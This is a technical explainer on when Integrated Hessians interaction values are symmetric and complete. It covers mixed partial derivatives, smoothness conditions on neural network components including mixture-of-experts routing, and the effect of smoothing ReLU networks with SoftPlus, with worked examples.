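According to *The equality of mixed partial derivatives under weak differentiability conditions* (Minguzzi, 2013), Euler and Clairaut both offered proofs of the theorem, but Lindelöf later found errors or unstated assumptions in all the early attempts he examined. Historians usually credit H. A. Schwarz with the first correct proof. Minguzzi credits Cauchy, who also assumed that ∂_1∂_1 f and ∂_2∂_2 f exist and are continuous. Schwarz removed that assumption. He also showed that if the first partial derivatives are continuous and one of the two mixed derivatives exists and is continuous, then the other exists and equals it.

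### Reducing the double integral to a single one

The integrands of the double integrals depend on α and β only through their product t = αβ, the fraction of the way from baseline to input. Many pairs give the same t, as ½ · ½ and ¼ · 1 both give ¼. Grouping the pairs by t turns each double integral into a single integral over t.

For any function g and a fixed β, substitute t = αβ, so dα = dt/β and t runs from 0 to β. Then change the order of integration:

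∫₀¹∫₀¹ g(αβ) dα dβ = ∫₀¹ g(t) (∫_t¹ dβ/β) dt = ∫₀¹ (−ln t) g(t) dt

The formulas for Integrated Hessians become

Γ_ij(x) = Δ_iΔ_j ∫₀¹ (−t ln t) ∂_j∂_i f(x′ + tΔ) dt for i ≠ j

Γ_ii(x) = Δ_i ∫₀¹ (−ln t) ∂_i f(x′ + tΔ) dt + Δ_i² ∫₀¹ (−t ln t) ∂_i∂_i f(x′ + tΔ) dt

Janizek and colleagues come close to this form when they treat αβ as the product of two random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That product has probability density −ln t. They do this in Expected Hessians, a version that averages the same formula over many baselines drawn from the training data. If the matrix is symmetric for each baseline, the average is symmetric too.

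The single integral shows how much each part of the path counts:

| Fraction of the way to the input, t | Weight on first derivatives, −ln t | Weight on second derivatives, −t ln t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on second derivatives peaks at t = 1/e, about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input, and falls to zero at both ends. The Hessian at the input therefore has zero weight, even though a simpler method would return that matrix. About 60% of the weight on second derivatives lies on the half of the path nearer the baseline, compared with about 85% of the weight on first derivatives.

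The weights −ln t and −t ln t integrate to 1 and ¼, so if the mixed partial derivative is a constant c, then Γ_ij = cΔ_iΔ_j/4, a quarter of the mixed difference between baseline and input. Γ_ij and Γ_ji together account for half of that difference. For x_1x_2, the other half enters the main effects through the first-derivative terms.

### Monomials and Taylor series

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's work contains a second route to symmetry that doesn't mention Schwarz's theorem. They start with monomials, which are products of powers such as x_1²x_2. Let m_i be the exponent of feature i and |m| the sum of all the exponents. For x_1²x_2, m = (2, 1) and |m| = 3. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives feature i the share m_i/|m| of the monomial's value. This is because, at a fraction α along the path, x_i times the slope in x_i equals m_i α^(|m|−1) times the monomial's value at the input,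 and integrating α^(|m|−1) from 0 to 1 gives 1/|m|.

The attribution φ_i is therefore the original monomial multiplied by a constant. A second application of Integrated Gradients multiplies it by m_j/|m|, so

Γ_ij = (m_i m_j / |m|²) × (value of the monomial at x)

This also holds for i = j. Multiplying by m_i/|m| and then by m_j/|m| gives the same result in either order, so the matrix is symmetric. The shares add up to 1 because the products m_i m_j sum to |m|². For a non-zero baseline, the same rule applies to products of powers of (x_i − x′_i).

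Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use x_1¹⁰⁰x_2 to illustrate how Integrated Gradients responds to exponents. Feature 1 gets 100/101 of the value and feature 2 gets 1/101. For Integrated Hessians, the monomial rule gives main effects of 10,000/10,201 for feature 1 and 1/10,201 for feature 2, and 100/10,201 for each of Γ_12 and Γ_21. The two interaction entries are equal even though the features have very different exponents.

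The single integral gives the same shares. Along the path, each second derivative of a monomial is a multiple of t^(|m|−2), and the integral of −t^(|m|−1) ln t from 0 to 1 is 1/|m|². For different features, the second derivative contributes a factor of m_i m_j. For the main effect, the second derivative contributes m_i(m_i − 1) and the first derivative contributes m_i, for a total of m_i².

Linearity extends the result from monomials to polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then extend it to analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point. They prove that the Integrated Hessians values of the Taylor polynomials converge to those of the function. Since each polynomial's matrix of values is symmetric, the function's matrix is too.

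Their argument assumes that the Taylor series at the baseline converges all the way to the input, which isn't guaranteed even for an analytic function. The series of the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) around zero converges only for |z| < π. For Sigmoid(x_1 + x_2) with a zero baseline and the input (2, 2), z reaches 4 and the series diverges. Integrated Hessians is still symmetric there, because the sigmoid is C² and the first route applies. Replacing the Taylor polynomials with other polynomials also fixes the argument, because every C² function on a box has polynomial approximations whose first and second derivatives converge uniformly to its own. Symmetry therefore carries over from polynomials to all C² functions.

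Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Hessians is the only method on analytic functions that is linear, follows the monomial rule, and gives values for a function that are the limit of its values for the function's Taylor polynomials. Because their proof assumes the monomial rule, it doesn't show that the rule is the right way to divide a monomial. Sarpong and Commey credit a uniqueness theorem to Janizek and colleagues, citing Theorem 1 of that group's paper, but that theorem is about how many points along the path are needed to approximate the values for a one-layer network.

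Interactions can be symmetric without derivatives. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses the term "serial" for methods that apply an attribution method to its own output, as Integrated Hessians does. One of its examples uses the Shapley value, which averages the change in output when a feature switches from baseline to input over every order in which the features can switch. Suppose the output, measured from the baseline, is x_1 with only feature 1 switched, 0 with only feature 2 switched and x_1 + I with both switched. Applying the Shapley value twice gives Γ_11 = x_1 + I/4, while Γ_12, Γ_21 and Γ_22 are all I/4. Integrated Hessians needs a smoothness condition because it uses derivatives, but this calculation uses only four predictions, so the symmetry holds even if the model's output jumps between those inputs.

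### When the second derivatives are not continuous

Continuous second derivatives are sufficient for symmetry but not necessary. The classical example of unequal mixed derivatives, due to Peano, is

P(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2(x_1² − x_2²)/(x_1² + x_2²), with P(0, 0) = 0

On the line x_1 = 0, the slope of P in x_1 is −x_2, so differentiating by x_2 gives ∂_2∂_1P = −1 at the origin. On the line x_2 = 0, the slope in x_2 is x_1, which gives ∂_1∂_2P = +1 at the origin, so the Hessian there is asymmetric.

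The proof of Schwarz's theorem fails here because the average over a rectangle depends on the rectangle's shape, however small it is, and so has no single limit. For a rectangle with one corner at the origin and sides h and k, the mixed difference divided by the area is (h² − k²)/(h² + k²). This is 0 for a square, close to −1 if h is much smaller than k, and close to +1 if k is much smaller than h.

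Integrated Hessians is nevertheless symmetric for this function with the origin as the baseline. Away from the origin, P has continuous derivatives of every order, so its mixed derivatives agree. They disagree only at the origin, the first point of the path, and a single point doesn't affect an integral. For example, at the input (2, 1), both mixed derivatives equal 171/125 = 1.368, and they keep this value along the whole path apart from the origin, so Γ_12 = Γ_21 = 2 · 1 · 1.368/4 = 0.684. The main effects are 0.556 and −0.724, and all four entries sum to P(2, 1) = 1.2.

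A third feature can spread the problem along an entire path. Let

f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = P(x_1 − x_3, x_2 − x_3)

with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1, 1). Every point on the path has three equal coordinates, so both arguments of P are always zero. The mixed derivatives are −1 and +1 at every point, and the formula gives Γ_12 = −¼ and Γ_21 = +¼. The row property fails too. The first row contains 0, −¼ and −¼, which add up to −½, although φ_1 is zero.

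This asymmetry occurs only for special inputs. If any feature changes slightly so that the three values are no longer all equal, the path touches the problem points only at the baseline, and the matrix is symmetric again. At (1.01, 1, 1), both entries are about +0.25. At (1, 1.01, 1), both are about −0.25. Peano's function is artificial, but it shows that applying Integrated Gradients twice doesn't guarantee a symmetric matrix without the smoothness condition.

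Several weaker conditions also rule out such cases. Minguzzi reports a theorem by Young that the mixed derivatives agree at a point if both first partial derivatives exist nearby and are differentiable at that point. Differentiable here means that a linear function approximates them in every direction, not only along the axes. Peano's function fails this test at the origin. Along the axes, ∂_1P matches the linear function −x_2, but at the point (h, h) that function equals −h, while ∂_1P equals +h.

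Sarpong and Commey similarly assume, for Integrated Hessians, that f is twice differentiable along the path and that its mixed derivatives exist and are integrable. If they mean "twice differentiable" in Young's sense, the mixed derivatives agree along the path. Moving the derivative inside the integral still requires a bound on how fast the gradient changes.

A Lipschitz gradient supplies this bound. A gradient is Lipschitz if the difference between its values at any two points is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Building on Tolstov's 1949 work, Minguzzi shows that, for functions of two variables, such a condition makes the mixed derivatives agree almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of zero area. A straight path also has zero area, so the mixed derivatives could disagree along a particular path. But almost every straight path from a fixed baseline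 has zero length inside the set where they disagree, so Integrated Hessians is symmetric for almost every input. The example with three features has a Lipschitz gradient, and (1, 1, 1) is one of the inputs where symmetry fails.

Jumps in the second derivatives therefore often leave symmetry intact. The mixed derivative of ½ max(0, x_1 + x_2)² jumps from 0 to 1 at the line x_1 + x_2 = 0. With baseline (−1, −1) and input (1, 1), the path crosses this line at its midpoint, and Γ_12 = Γ_21 ≈ 0.40. With baseline (−1, 1) and input (1, −1), the whole path lies on the line, where the mixed derivatives don't exist, so Γ_12 and Γ_21 are undefined and can't be compared.

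*On the mixed derivatives of a separately twice differentiable function* (2016) proves that if ∂_1∂_1 f and ∂_2∂_2 f exist on a square and their squares have finite integrals, then the mixed derivatives exist and agree almost everywhere. The theorem requires no assumptions about the mixed derivatives themselves.

Under weaker conditions than these, the mixed derivatives can disagree. Peano's function has all four second derivatives at every point, but its mixed derivatives disagree at the origin. Another theorem by Tolstov, which Minguzzi quotes as saying that the mixed derivatives agree throughout a region if all four second derivatives exist everywhere in it, can therefore hold only almost everywhere. If only the two mixed derivatives exist, they need not agree even almost everywhere. Tolstov constructed a function with continuous first derivatives whose mixed derivatives exist everywhere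 but disagree on a set of positive area.

| Condition on f | Where the mixed derivatives agree | Symmetry of Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous second derivatives | Everywhere | Every baseline and input |
| Lipschitz gradient, with first derivatives differentiable along the path | Along that path | That baseline and input |
| Lipschitz gradient only | Almost everywhere | Almost every input for a given baseline |
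| Continuous first derivatives, with mixed derivatives that merely exist | Possibly not on a set of positive area | No guarantee |

Networks built with ReLU generally meet none of these conditions, because their gradient jumps at each kink.

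## Checking whether a network has continuous second derivatives

Janizek and colleagues call it "straightforward to show" that existing neural networks have continuous second partial derivatives, and exclude ReLU in a footnote. They are right about several networks in their own paper, including DistilBERT, which classifies film reviews and uses GELU activations, a heart disease model that uses SoftPlus, and a sanity-check network that uses tanh. But they compare DistilBERT with a convolutional network that contains a max-pooling layer, and max pooling has kinks just as ReLU does. Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, their remedy for ReLU networks, doesn't remove those kinks. Some large open-weight language models released since then are not even continuous, because their output can jump.

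### Why it is enough to check the components

A network combines simple operations through sums, products and composition, and all three preserve continuous second derivatives. For sums this is immediate. For a product of two C² functions u and v, the product rule gives

∂_j∂_i(uv) = v ∂_j∂_i u + ∂_i u ∂_j v + ∂_j u ∂_i v + u ∂_j∂_i v

and every term on the right is continuous. For an activation function g applied to u, the chain rule gives

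∂_j∂_i g(u) = g″(u) ∂_i u ∂_j u + g′(u) ∂_j∂_i u

which is continuous if g and u are both C². An operation with several inputs adds more terms of the same kind. Quotients are safe if the denominator is never zero. Applying these rules layer by layer shows that a network is C² if all its components are.

A network can have continuous second derivatives even if some of its components don't. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z because the two kinks cancel. A component that fails the check is therefore a reason to look more closely at the network, but doesn't prove that the network lacks continuous second derivatives.

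Several papers apply this argument to transformers, the architecture of most language models. *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees* (2024) proves that a transformer with a smooth activation function is smooth. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) prove that the standard components are real analytic, which implies continuous derivatives of every order. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* specifies that this requires a fixed sequence length, attention mask and computational graph, and a positive constant in the denominator of every normalisation.

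The proof also has to treat the network as a function of its input, because interaction symmetry needs continuous second derivatives with respect to the input. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) instead treats the network as an analytic function of its parameters, which is useful for studying training.

### The components

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh | C² | Exponentials divided by positive sums |
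| SoftPlus | C² | Logarithm of a number above 1 |
| GELU, zΦ(z) | C² | z times the normal distribution function Φ |
| SiLU, also known as Swish | C² | z times a sigmoid |
| Mish | C² | z times the tanh of SoftPlus |
| Softmax | C² | Exponentials divided by their sum |
| Layer or RMS normalisation with a positive constant | C² | The denominator can't reach zero |
| Squared ReLU | Continuous gradient only | The second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at zero |
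| ELU with α = 1 | Continuous gradient only | The second derivative drops from 1 to 0 at zero |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value | Kinked | The slope jumps at zero |
| Max pooling | Kinked | The gradient switches to another input at a tie |
| Hard top-k expert routing | Discontinuous | The output can jump when the selection changes |
| Rounding and quantisation of activations | Discontinuous | The output moves in steps |

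GELU and squared ReLU have similar graphs near zero but different second derivatives. Let p(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), the derivative of Φ. The first derivative of GELU is Φ(z) + z p(z). Since p′(z) = −z p(z), the second derivative is

GELU″(z) = (2 − z²) p(z)

GELU's second derivative at zero is 2/√(2π) ≈ 0.80, and it approaches this value from either side. For squared ReLU, max(0, z)², the first derivative is 2 max(0, z). The slope of this first derivative is 0 to the left of zero and 2 to the right, so squared ReLU has no second derivative at zero.

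Despite this jump, a network whose only non-smooth operation is squared ReLU has symmetric interaction values for almost every input, because sums, products and compositions keep the network's gradient Lipschitz on any bounded region.

Max pooling is a more serious problem. For max(x_1, x_2) with a zero baseline and the input (2, 1), x_1 is larger than x_2 along the whole path, so every second derivative there is zero and Γ_12 = Γ_21 = 0. These values are symmetric, but they don't reflect the interaction, since the mixed difference is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1. At the input (1, 1), the features tie along the whole path, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that even Integrated Gradients is undefined there.

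### Hard selection can break symmetry

Many large language models use a mixture of experts. A layer contains many smaller blocks, called experts, instead of one large block, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). When a small change in the input changes which experts are picked, the output can jump.

To see the effect on interaction values, suppose a model with two features outputs x_1 when x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 and 3x_2 otherwise. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), the path switches experts halfway, where the output jumps from ½ to 3/2. Integrated Gradients integrates only gradients, so it gives ½ to feature 1 and 3/2 to feature 2. These add up to 2, although the output rises by 3, because they leave out the jump of 1.

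Applying Integrated Gradients again produces an asymmetric matrix. When x_1 + x_2 > 1, the first expert is active on a fraction 1/(x_1 + x_2) of the path, so

φ_1 = x_1/(x_1 + x_2) and φ_2 = 3x_2 − 3x_2/(x_1 + x_2)

Differentiating each with respect to the other feature and integrating along the second half of the path gives Γ_12 = −(ln 2)/4 ≈ −0.17 and Γ_21 = 3(ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.52. This asymmetry persists if either feature changes slightly, unlike the asymmetry in the three-feature example built from Peano's function, which depends on a special input.

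Software that evaluates the second-derivative formula wouldn't reveal this. Both experts are linear, so the formula sets the two interactions to zero:

| Calculation | Γ_11 | Γ_12 | Γ_21 | Γ_22 | Sum (the output changes by 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients applied twice | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Second-derivative formula | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.31 |

The second row is perfectly symmetric but further from complete, so for models with hard routing, the sum of the entries is a better check than their symmetry.

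The jumps in a real model may be much smaller. Routers commonly weight each selected expert by its score, and at a switch the outgoing and incoming experts have equal scores. The layer's output then jumps by roughly their shared weight times the difference between their outputs. But a long text has many tokens, each routed at many layers, so one path can cross many switches.

### Three current architectures

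The easiest case is a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models and names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. For a token representation x, a SwiGLU block computes

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

where the W are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is a product of smooth functions followed by a linear map. A dense model that combines it with ordinary softmax attention and RMS normalisation with a positive constant is C² everywhere. The claim by Janizek and colleagues holds for such models, though not for the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.

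*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes squared ReLU as the activation in the expert layers, RMSNorm as the normalisation, and a learnt router with sigmoid gating that activates 6 of 128 experts. The model fails the check because squared ReLU makes its second derivatives jump even while the routing stays constant, and the output itself can jump where the routing changes.

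A larger model in the family adds quantisation. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA rounded weights and activations to a 4-bit format in most linear layers during training. Rounding the weights doesn't affect smoothness, because they are constants once training ends. Rounding the activations does, because it is a step function, with zero slope between jumps and no defined slope at them. NVIDIA also released a 16-bit version, which is better for computing derivatives. All computer arithmetic rounds, but in 32-bit precision the steps are usually small enough to ignore.

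*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with many unusual components, most of which have continuous second derivatives. The router computes its scores as the square root of SoftPlus, which is smooth because SoftPlus is always positive. The connections between layers use sigmoids and a procedure that takes the exponential of each entry in a matrix, then normalises the columns and rows 20 times. This procedure is also smooth because the normalisation is a finite number of divisions by positive numbers.

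The selection steps fail this check. Most layers choose experts by score, and the sparse attention layers also choose which stored entries each token may use. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later model, layers reuse these attention selections, so one change in selection can affect several layers at once. The first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 instead assign experts by a fixed function of the token's identity, which doesn't change as the embedding moves along the path. But the model must then use the input's token identities at the baseline too, so f(x′) may differ from the model's output for a real text made of padding tokens.

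| Model | C² everywhere? | While all selections stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer with SwiGLU | Yes | No selections to change |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | No | Continuous gradient, jumping second derivatives |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No | C² if the experts' activation is smooth |

The attention layers need checking as well as the expert layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys eleven high-performing open-weight models as of September 2026 and finds both full attention and several kinds of sparse attention among them. A fixed causal mask or sliding window doesn't introduce discontinuities, because it depends only on the tokens' positions.

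For a particular prediction, one can record which experts and attention entries the model selects at many points between the baseline and the input. If the selections never change and the scores aren't close to a tie, the model behaves along that path like one with fixed selections. If they do change, one option is to freeze the selections made at the input. This removes the jumps, but the interaction values then describe the frozen model rather than the original. They add up to f(x) minus the frozen model's output at the baseline, and they leave out any influence the features had on the choice of experts.

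### Tokens and their embeddings

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which are discrete, so its output has no derivatives with respect to them. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers, and the computation after that step can have derivatives. Janizek and colleagues therefore compute interactions between the coordinates of the embeddings, with the zero embedding as baseline, and sum them to get one value per pair of words.

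Write (a, p) for coordinate p of token a. The value for tokens a and b is

G_ab = Σ_p Σ_q Γ_(a,p)(b,q)

The paper's convolutional network uses 32-dimensional word embeddings, so the five words of "this movie was not bad" have 160 coordinates in total. The full 160 × 160 matrix has 25,600 entries, and each G_ab is the sum of the 1,024 entries in one 32 × 32 block.

Summing preserves symmetry. The block for (b, a) contains the entries Γ_(b,q)(a,p), and if each equals Γ_(a,p)(b,q), the two blocks have the same sum, so G_ba = G_ab. Completeness carries over because every entry belongs to exactly one block:

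Σ_a Σ_b G_ab = f(x) − f(x′)

For the same reason, row a of G adds up to the token's attribution, Σ_p φ_(a,p).

The sum must include every pair of coordinates. If the output is the first coordinate of token 1 times the second coordinate of token 2, and both equal 1, then G_12 = ¼, but summing only over matching coordinates, p = q, would give 0. Taking absolute values before summing would preserve symmetry but lose completeness. A token's main effect, G_aa, also includes interactions between coordinates of its embedding. If the output is the product of one token's two coordinates, and both equal 1, the coordinates' main effects sum to ½, but the token's main effect is 1.

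The zero baseline can make numerical approximation difficult even for a smooth model. Suppose a model applies RMS normalisation directly to an embedding whose entries have a root mean square of 1. At a fraction t of the path, the normalised embedding is t/√(t² + ε) times the original. With ε = 10⁻⁵, this factor reaches 0.95 at t ≈ 0.01, so nearly all the change happens in the first hundredth of the path. The second derivatives are continuous but very large in that stretch, so a numerical approximation needs many points close to the baseline.

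Points between the baseline and the input usually aren't embeddings of any token, so training may do little to determine the model's behavior there. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* tested small transformers trained on modular arithmetic at points along a straight line from the embedding of a familiar instruction to that of an unfamiliar one. The transformers were smooth along the whole line, but with 64 examples in the prompt, the largest gap between their output probabilities and those of a reference predictor averaged 0.10 when the two embeddings were a quarter of the typical distance apart, and 0.56 at four times that distance.

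## ReLU networks: zero second derivatives and how to smooth them

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its kinks divide the input space into regions, and within a region each unit either always passes its input on or always outputs zero, so the network is linear there. Its second derivatives are zero inside every region and don't exist on the kinks. Many image classifiers have this form, including the popular ResNet and VGG families, whose only activation function is ReLU (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, *SmoothHess*, 2023).

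Deep learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule operation by operation. For a ReLU network, it returns a Hessian full of zeros, so the interaction values are also zero. These values pass any test of interaction symmetry because 0 = 0, but testing the completeness axiom reveals the error.

### What the zero Hessian leaves out

The function f = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), and 0 at the zero baseline or with only one feature present. The mixed difference is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the whole change in output. On the straight path from the baseline to the input, the output at (t, t) is ReLU(2t − 1). Both partial derivatives of f are 0 on the first half of this path and 1 on the second.

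The second-derivative formula for Integrated Hessians gives Γ_12 = Γ_21 = 0. Only the first-derivative term of each main effect remains:

Γ_11 = Γ_22 = ∫_½¹ (−ln t) dt = (1 − ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.153

The four entries sum to 0.307 instead of 1. The formula has lost the interaction and more than two thirds of the output.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restrict Integrated Hessians to functions whose second derivatives can be integrated along the path. This example meets that condition because the second derivatives are zero everywhere on the path except the midpoint. The integral can therefore exist even when the matrix is incomplete.

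The total can also be too large. For any piecewise linear network whose path crosses its kinks at isolated points, the formula's entries sum to

∫₀¹ (−ln t) · (slope of f along the path at t) dt

The weight −ln t averages 1 over the path but is much larger near the baseline. If the output rises late in the path, as above, the total is too small. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2) rises by the same amount, but in the first half of the path, so its total is too large, at 1.693.

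A ReLU network's Hessian can be non-zero and still miss the interactions that come from the kinks. If the network's last step is a sigmoid σ that turns its score g(x) into a probability, automatic differentiation handles the sigmoid's curvature correctly but sets the second derivatives of g to zero. Torop and colleagues note that one earlier method, which explains the loss of a ReLU classifier, relies on this kind of curvature from the final step, which isn't available for a network's raw scores, internal neurons or regression outputs.

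### Integrated Gradients applied twice

The definition Γ_ij = φ_j(φ_i) doesn't mention second derivatives, and for this network it gives a complete answer. On the line from the origin to a point z, the unit switches on at the fraction 1/(z_1 + z_2), so when z_1 + z_2 > 1

φ_1(z) = z_1 (1 − 1/(z_1 + z_2))

and φ_1 is zero otherwise. Differentiating with respect to z_2 gives z_1/(z_1 + z_2)², which is 1/(4t) at the point (t, t). Hence

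Γ_12 = ∫_½¹ dt/(4t) = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

The derivative with respect to z_1 at the same point is 1 − 1/(4t), which gives a main effect of ½ − (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.327. Each row sums to its feature's attribution, ½, and the whole matrix sums to 1.

| | Γ_11 and Γ_22 | Γ_12 and Γ_21 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-derivative formula | 0.153 | 0 | 0.307 |
| Integrated Gradients applied twice | 0.327 | 0.173 | 1 |

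The two calculations differ at the step that moves the derivative inside the integral. Raising z_2 makes the unit switch on earlier, so feature 1 has a slope of 1 over a longer stretch of the line and φ_1 grows. Inside the integral, the derivative is taken separately at each fixed fraction of the line. The slope there is either 0 or 1, and its derivative is zero in both cases, so the result omits the effect of the shift in the switching point.

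Automatic differentiation gives zero again if φ_1 is computed as an average of gradients at, say, 50 points, because each gradient is piecewise constant. Finite differences of φ_1 can recover the interaction without smoothing, but the change in z_2 must be large enough to move the switching point past several of the 50 points. The more common remedy is to change the network.

### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

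Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus and leave the weights alone:

SoftPlus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The network does not need retraining. The positive number β controls how sharp the bend is and is unrelated to the integration variable β in the derivation of Integrated Hessians. Their paper misprints the exponent as −βx; it should be βx. With the wrong sign, the function approaches ReLU(−x), so code that follows the printed formula would switch units off when they should be on. As a check, SoftPlus(5) at β = 10 should be very close to 5, but the misprinted formula gives almost 0.

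The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump centred on z = 0. Its height is β/4 and its width is proportional to 1/β, and the area under it is always 1. A larger β squeezes the bump without shrinking its area, so an integral across the bend still registers it. For the example, the change in output is exactly 1 at every β, because SoftPlus_β(1) − SoftPlus_β(−1) = 1. Numerical integration gives:

| β | Γ_11 and Γ_22 | Γ_12 and Γ_21 | Total |
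|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.059 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.331 | 0.169 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.327 | 0.173 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.327 | 0.173 | 1 |

The limit agrees with Integrated Gradients applied twice to the original ReLU network. This confirms that the kink carries an interaction of 0.173 and that the second-derivative formula misses it because the interchange step isn't valid for ReLU.

At β = 1, the bump spreads over the whole path and beyond it, and about two thirds of the interaction moves into the main effects. Symmetry and completeness hold just as well as at β = 100, so a user can't detect that β is too small by checking either axiom.

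Whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the weights. For any positive c, (1/c)ReLU(cz) is the same function as ReLU(z), but (1/c)SoftPlus_β(cz) equals SoftPlus_{cβ}(z). For example, ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) and ⅒ReLU(10x_1 + 10x_2 − 10) are the same function, but with β = 1 the first network gets an interaction of 0.059 and the second 0.169. Integrated Hessians satisfies implementation invariance, but smoothing the units and then applying Integrated Hessians does not. The violation disappears in the limit of large β if the interaction values converge.

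### The evidence that smoothing changes little

Janizek and colleagues justify the replacement by citing *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), which they say proved that outputs and attributions are "minimally perturbed". The paper's experiments support this at large β, but it contains no such theorem.

To show that explanations are easy to manipulate, Dombrowski and colleagues altered images by barely visible amounts so that the classification stayed the same but the explanation came to resemble that of a different image. Finding such alterations requires the gradient of the explanation, which for ReLU networks often depends on second derivatives that are zero. They therefore searched using a SoftPlus copy of the network, usually raising β from 10 to 100 along the way, and then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network.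 The manipulations carried over for six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, each tested on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images. This is indirect evidence that the two networks' explanations are close. In their supplement, they also compare gradient maps directly and find that those of the SoftPlus network approach those of the ReLU network as β grows. For one architecture, DenseNet-121, they had to raise β from 30 to 300 instead because the maps at smaller β didn't resemble those of the ReLU network.

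Their main theorem bounds how much a SoftPlus network's normalised gradient can change between two nearby inputs with the same output. The bound is βC times the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output, where C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore makes explanations harder to manipulate, and they recommend a value around 1 for that purpose. Recovering the original network's interaction values requires a larger β, and in the example above, β = 1 hides most of the interaction.

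For a single unit, SoftPlus exceeds ReLU by at most (ln 2)/β, at z = 0, which is 0.069 when β = 10. The excess is never negative, so the errors of different units cancel only if their outgoing weights have opposite signs. A hundred units near z = 0 with outgoing weights of 1 could shift the output by almost 7. The completeness check on a smoothed network should use the smoothed network's own change in output, and a separate comparison should check that this change is close to the original network's.

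The 2025 journal version of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that, when SoftPlus replaces ReLU, the network's output converges uniformly to that of the original as β grows, and its Integrated Gradients values converge to the original values. The proof covers feed-forward networks with finitely many units, built from ReLU and analytic layers. This includes max pooling, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The theorem doesn't give the error at any particular β, although the paper's introduction describes the two sets of attributions as coinciding.

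Convergence of the attributions also requires that, at almost every point of the path, the original network is locally equal to an analytic function and the SoftPlus gradients converge to the network's gradient. The path can therefore cross kinks at isolated points but can't run along one.

This theorem implies that the row sums of the Integrated Hessians matrix converge, since they equal the attributions, but the individual entries can still diverge. Consider f = ReLU(x_1 − x_2 + (x_1 − ½)²) on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the point (t, t) the argument of ReLU is (t − ½)², which is zero only at the midpoint, so the condition holds and the attributions converge to 1 and −1. But Γ_12 grows like −0.23√β, because the path touches the kink without crossing it and stays inside the bump for a length proportional to 1/√β, while the height of the bump is proportional to β.

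### Paths along a kink and close to one

Max pooling gives a starker case. Rewriting max(x_1, x_2) with ReLU and then replacing the ReLU gives the smooth maximum

f_β(x) = (1/β) log(e^(βx_1) + e^(βx_2))

On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the original maximum has no Integrated Gradients values, the smooth maximum has sensible ones: ½ for each feature at every β. Its mixed partial derivative on the diagonal is the constant −β/4, and the weight −t ln t integrates to ¼, so

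Γ_12 = Γ_21 = −β/16 and Γ_11 = Γ_22 = ½ + β/16

At every β, the matrix is symmetric, its rows sum to the attributions, and its entries sum to 1, the exact change in output. But the interaction grows in magnitude without limit as β increases. At β = 100, the main effects are 6.75 and the interactions are −6.25, while the output rises by 1. The mixed difference of the smooth maximum stays between −1 and 0 for every β.

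This growth is about as fast as possible. In proving their theorem, Dombrowski and colleagues bound the size of the Hessian of a layered SoftPlus network by β times a constant that depends on the network's weights. Since the weighting on second derivatives integrates to ¼, interaction values in such a network grow at most linearly in β.

A tie between two features along an entire path might seem too special to matter, but equal pixel values are common in images, and inputs close to a tie cause trouble as well. At the input (1, 0.9), feature 1 is the larger one everywhere after the baseline. Integrated Gradients applied twice to the true maximum gives Γ_12 = 0, and the smoothed values do converge to 0, but slowly and by a roundabout route:

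| β | Γ_12 at (1, 1) | Γ_12 at (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 10 | −0.63 | −0.53 |
| 30 | −1.88 | −1.11 |
| 100 | −6.25 | −1.03 |
| 1,000 | −62.5 | −0.25 |
| Limit | −∞ | 0 |

At moderate β, the bump around the kink is wide enough to overlap a path that starts on the kink at the baseline and never returns to it. Someone who tried only β = 30 and β = 100 would get similar results and might conclude that the result had settled near −1. Comparing several values of β is still the best available test, but the values should span more than a factor of ten.

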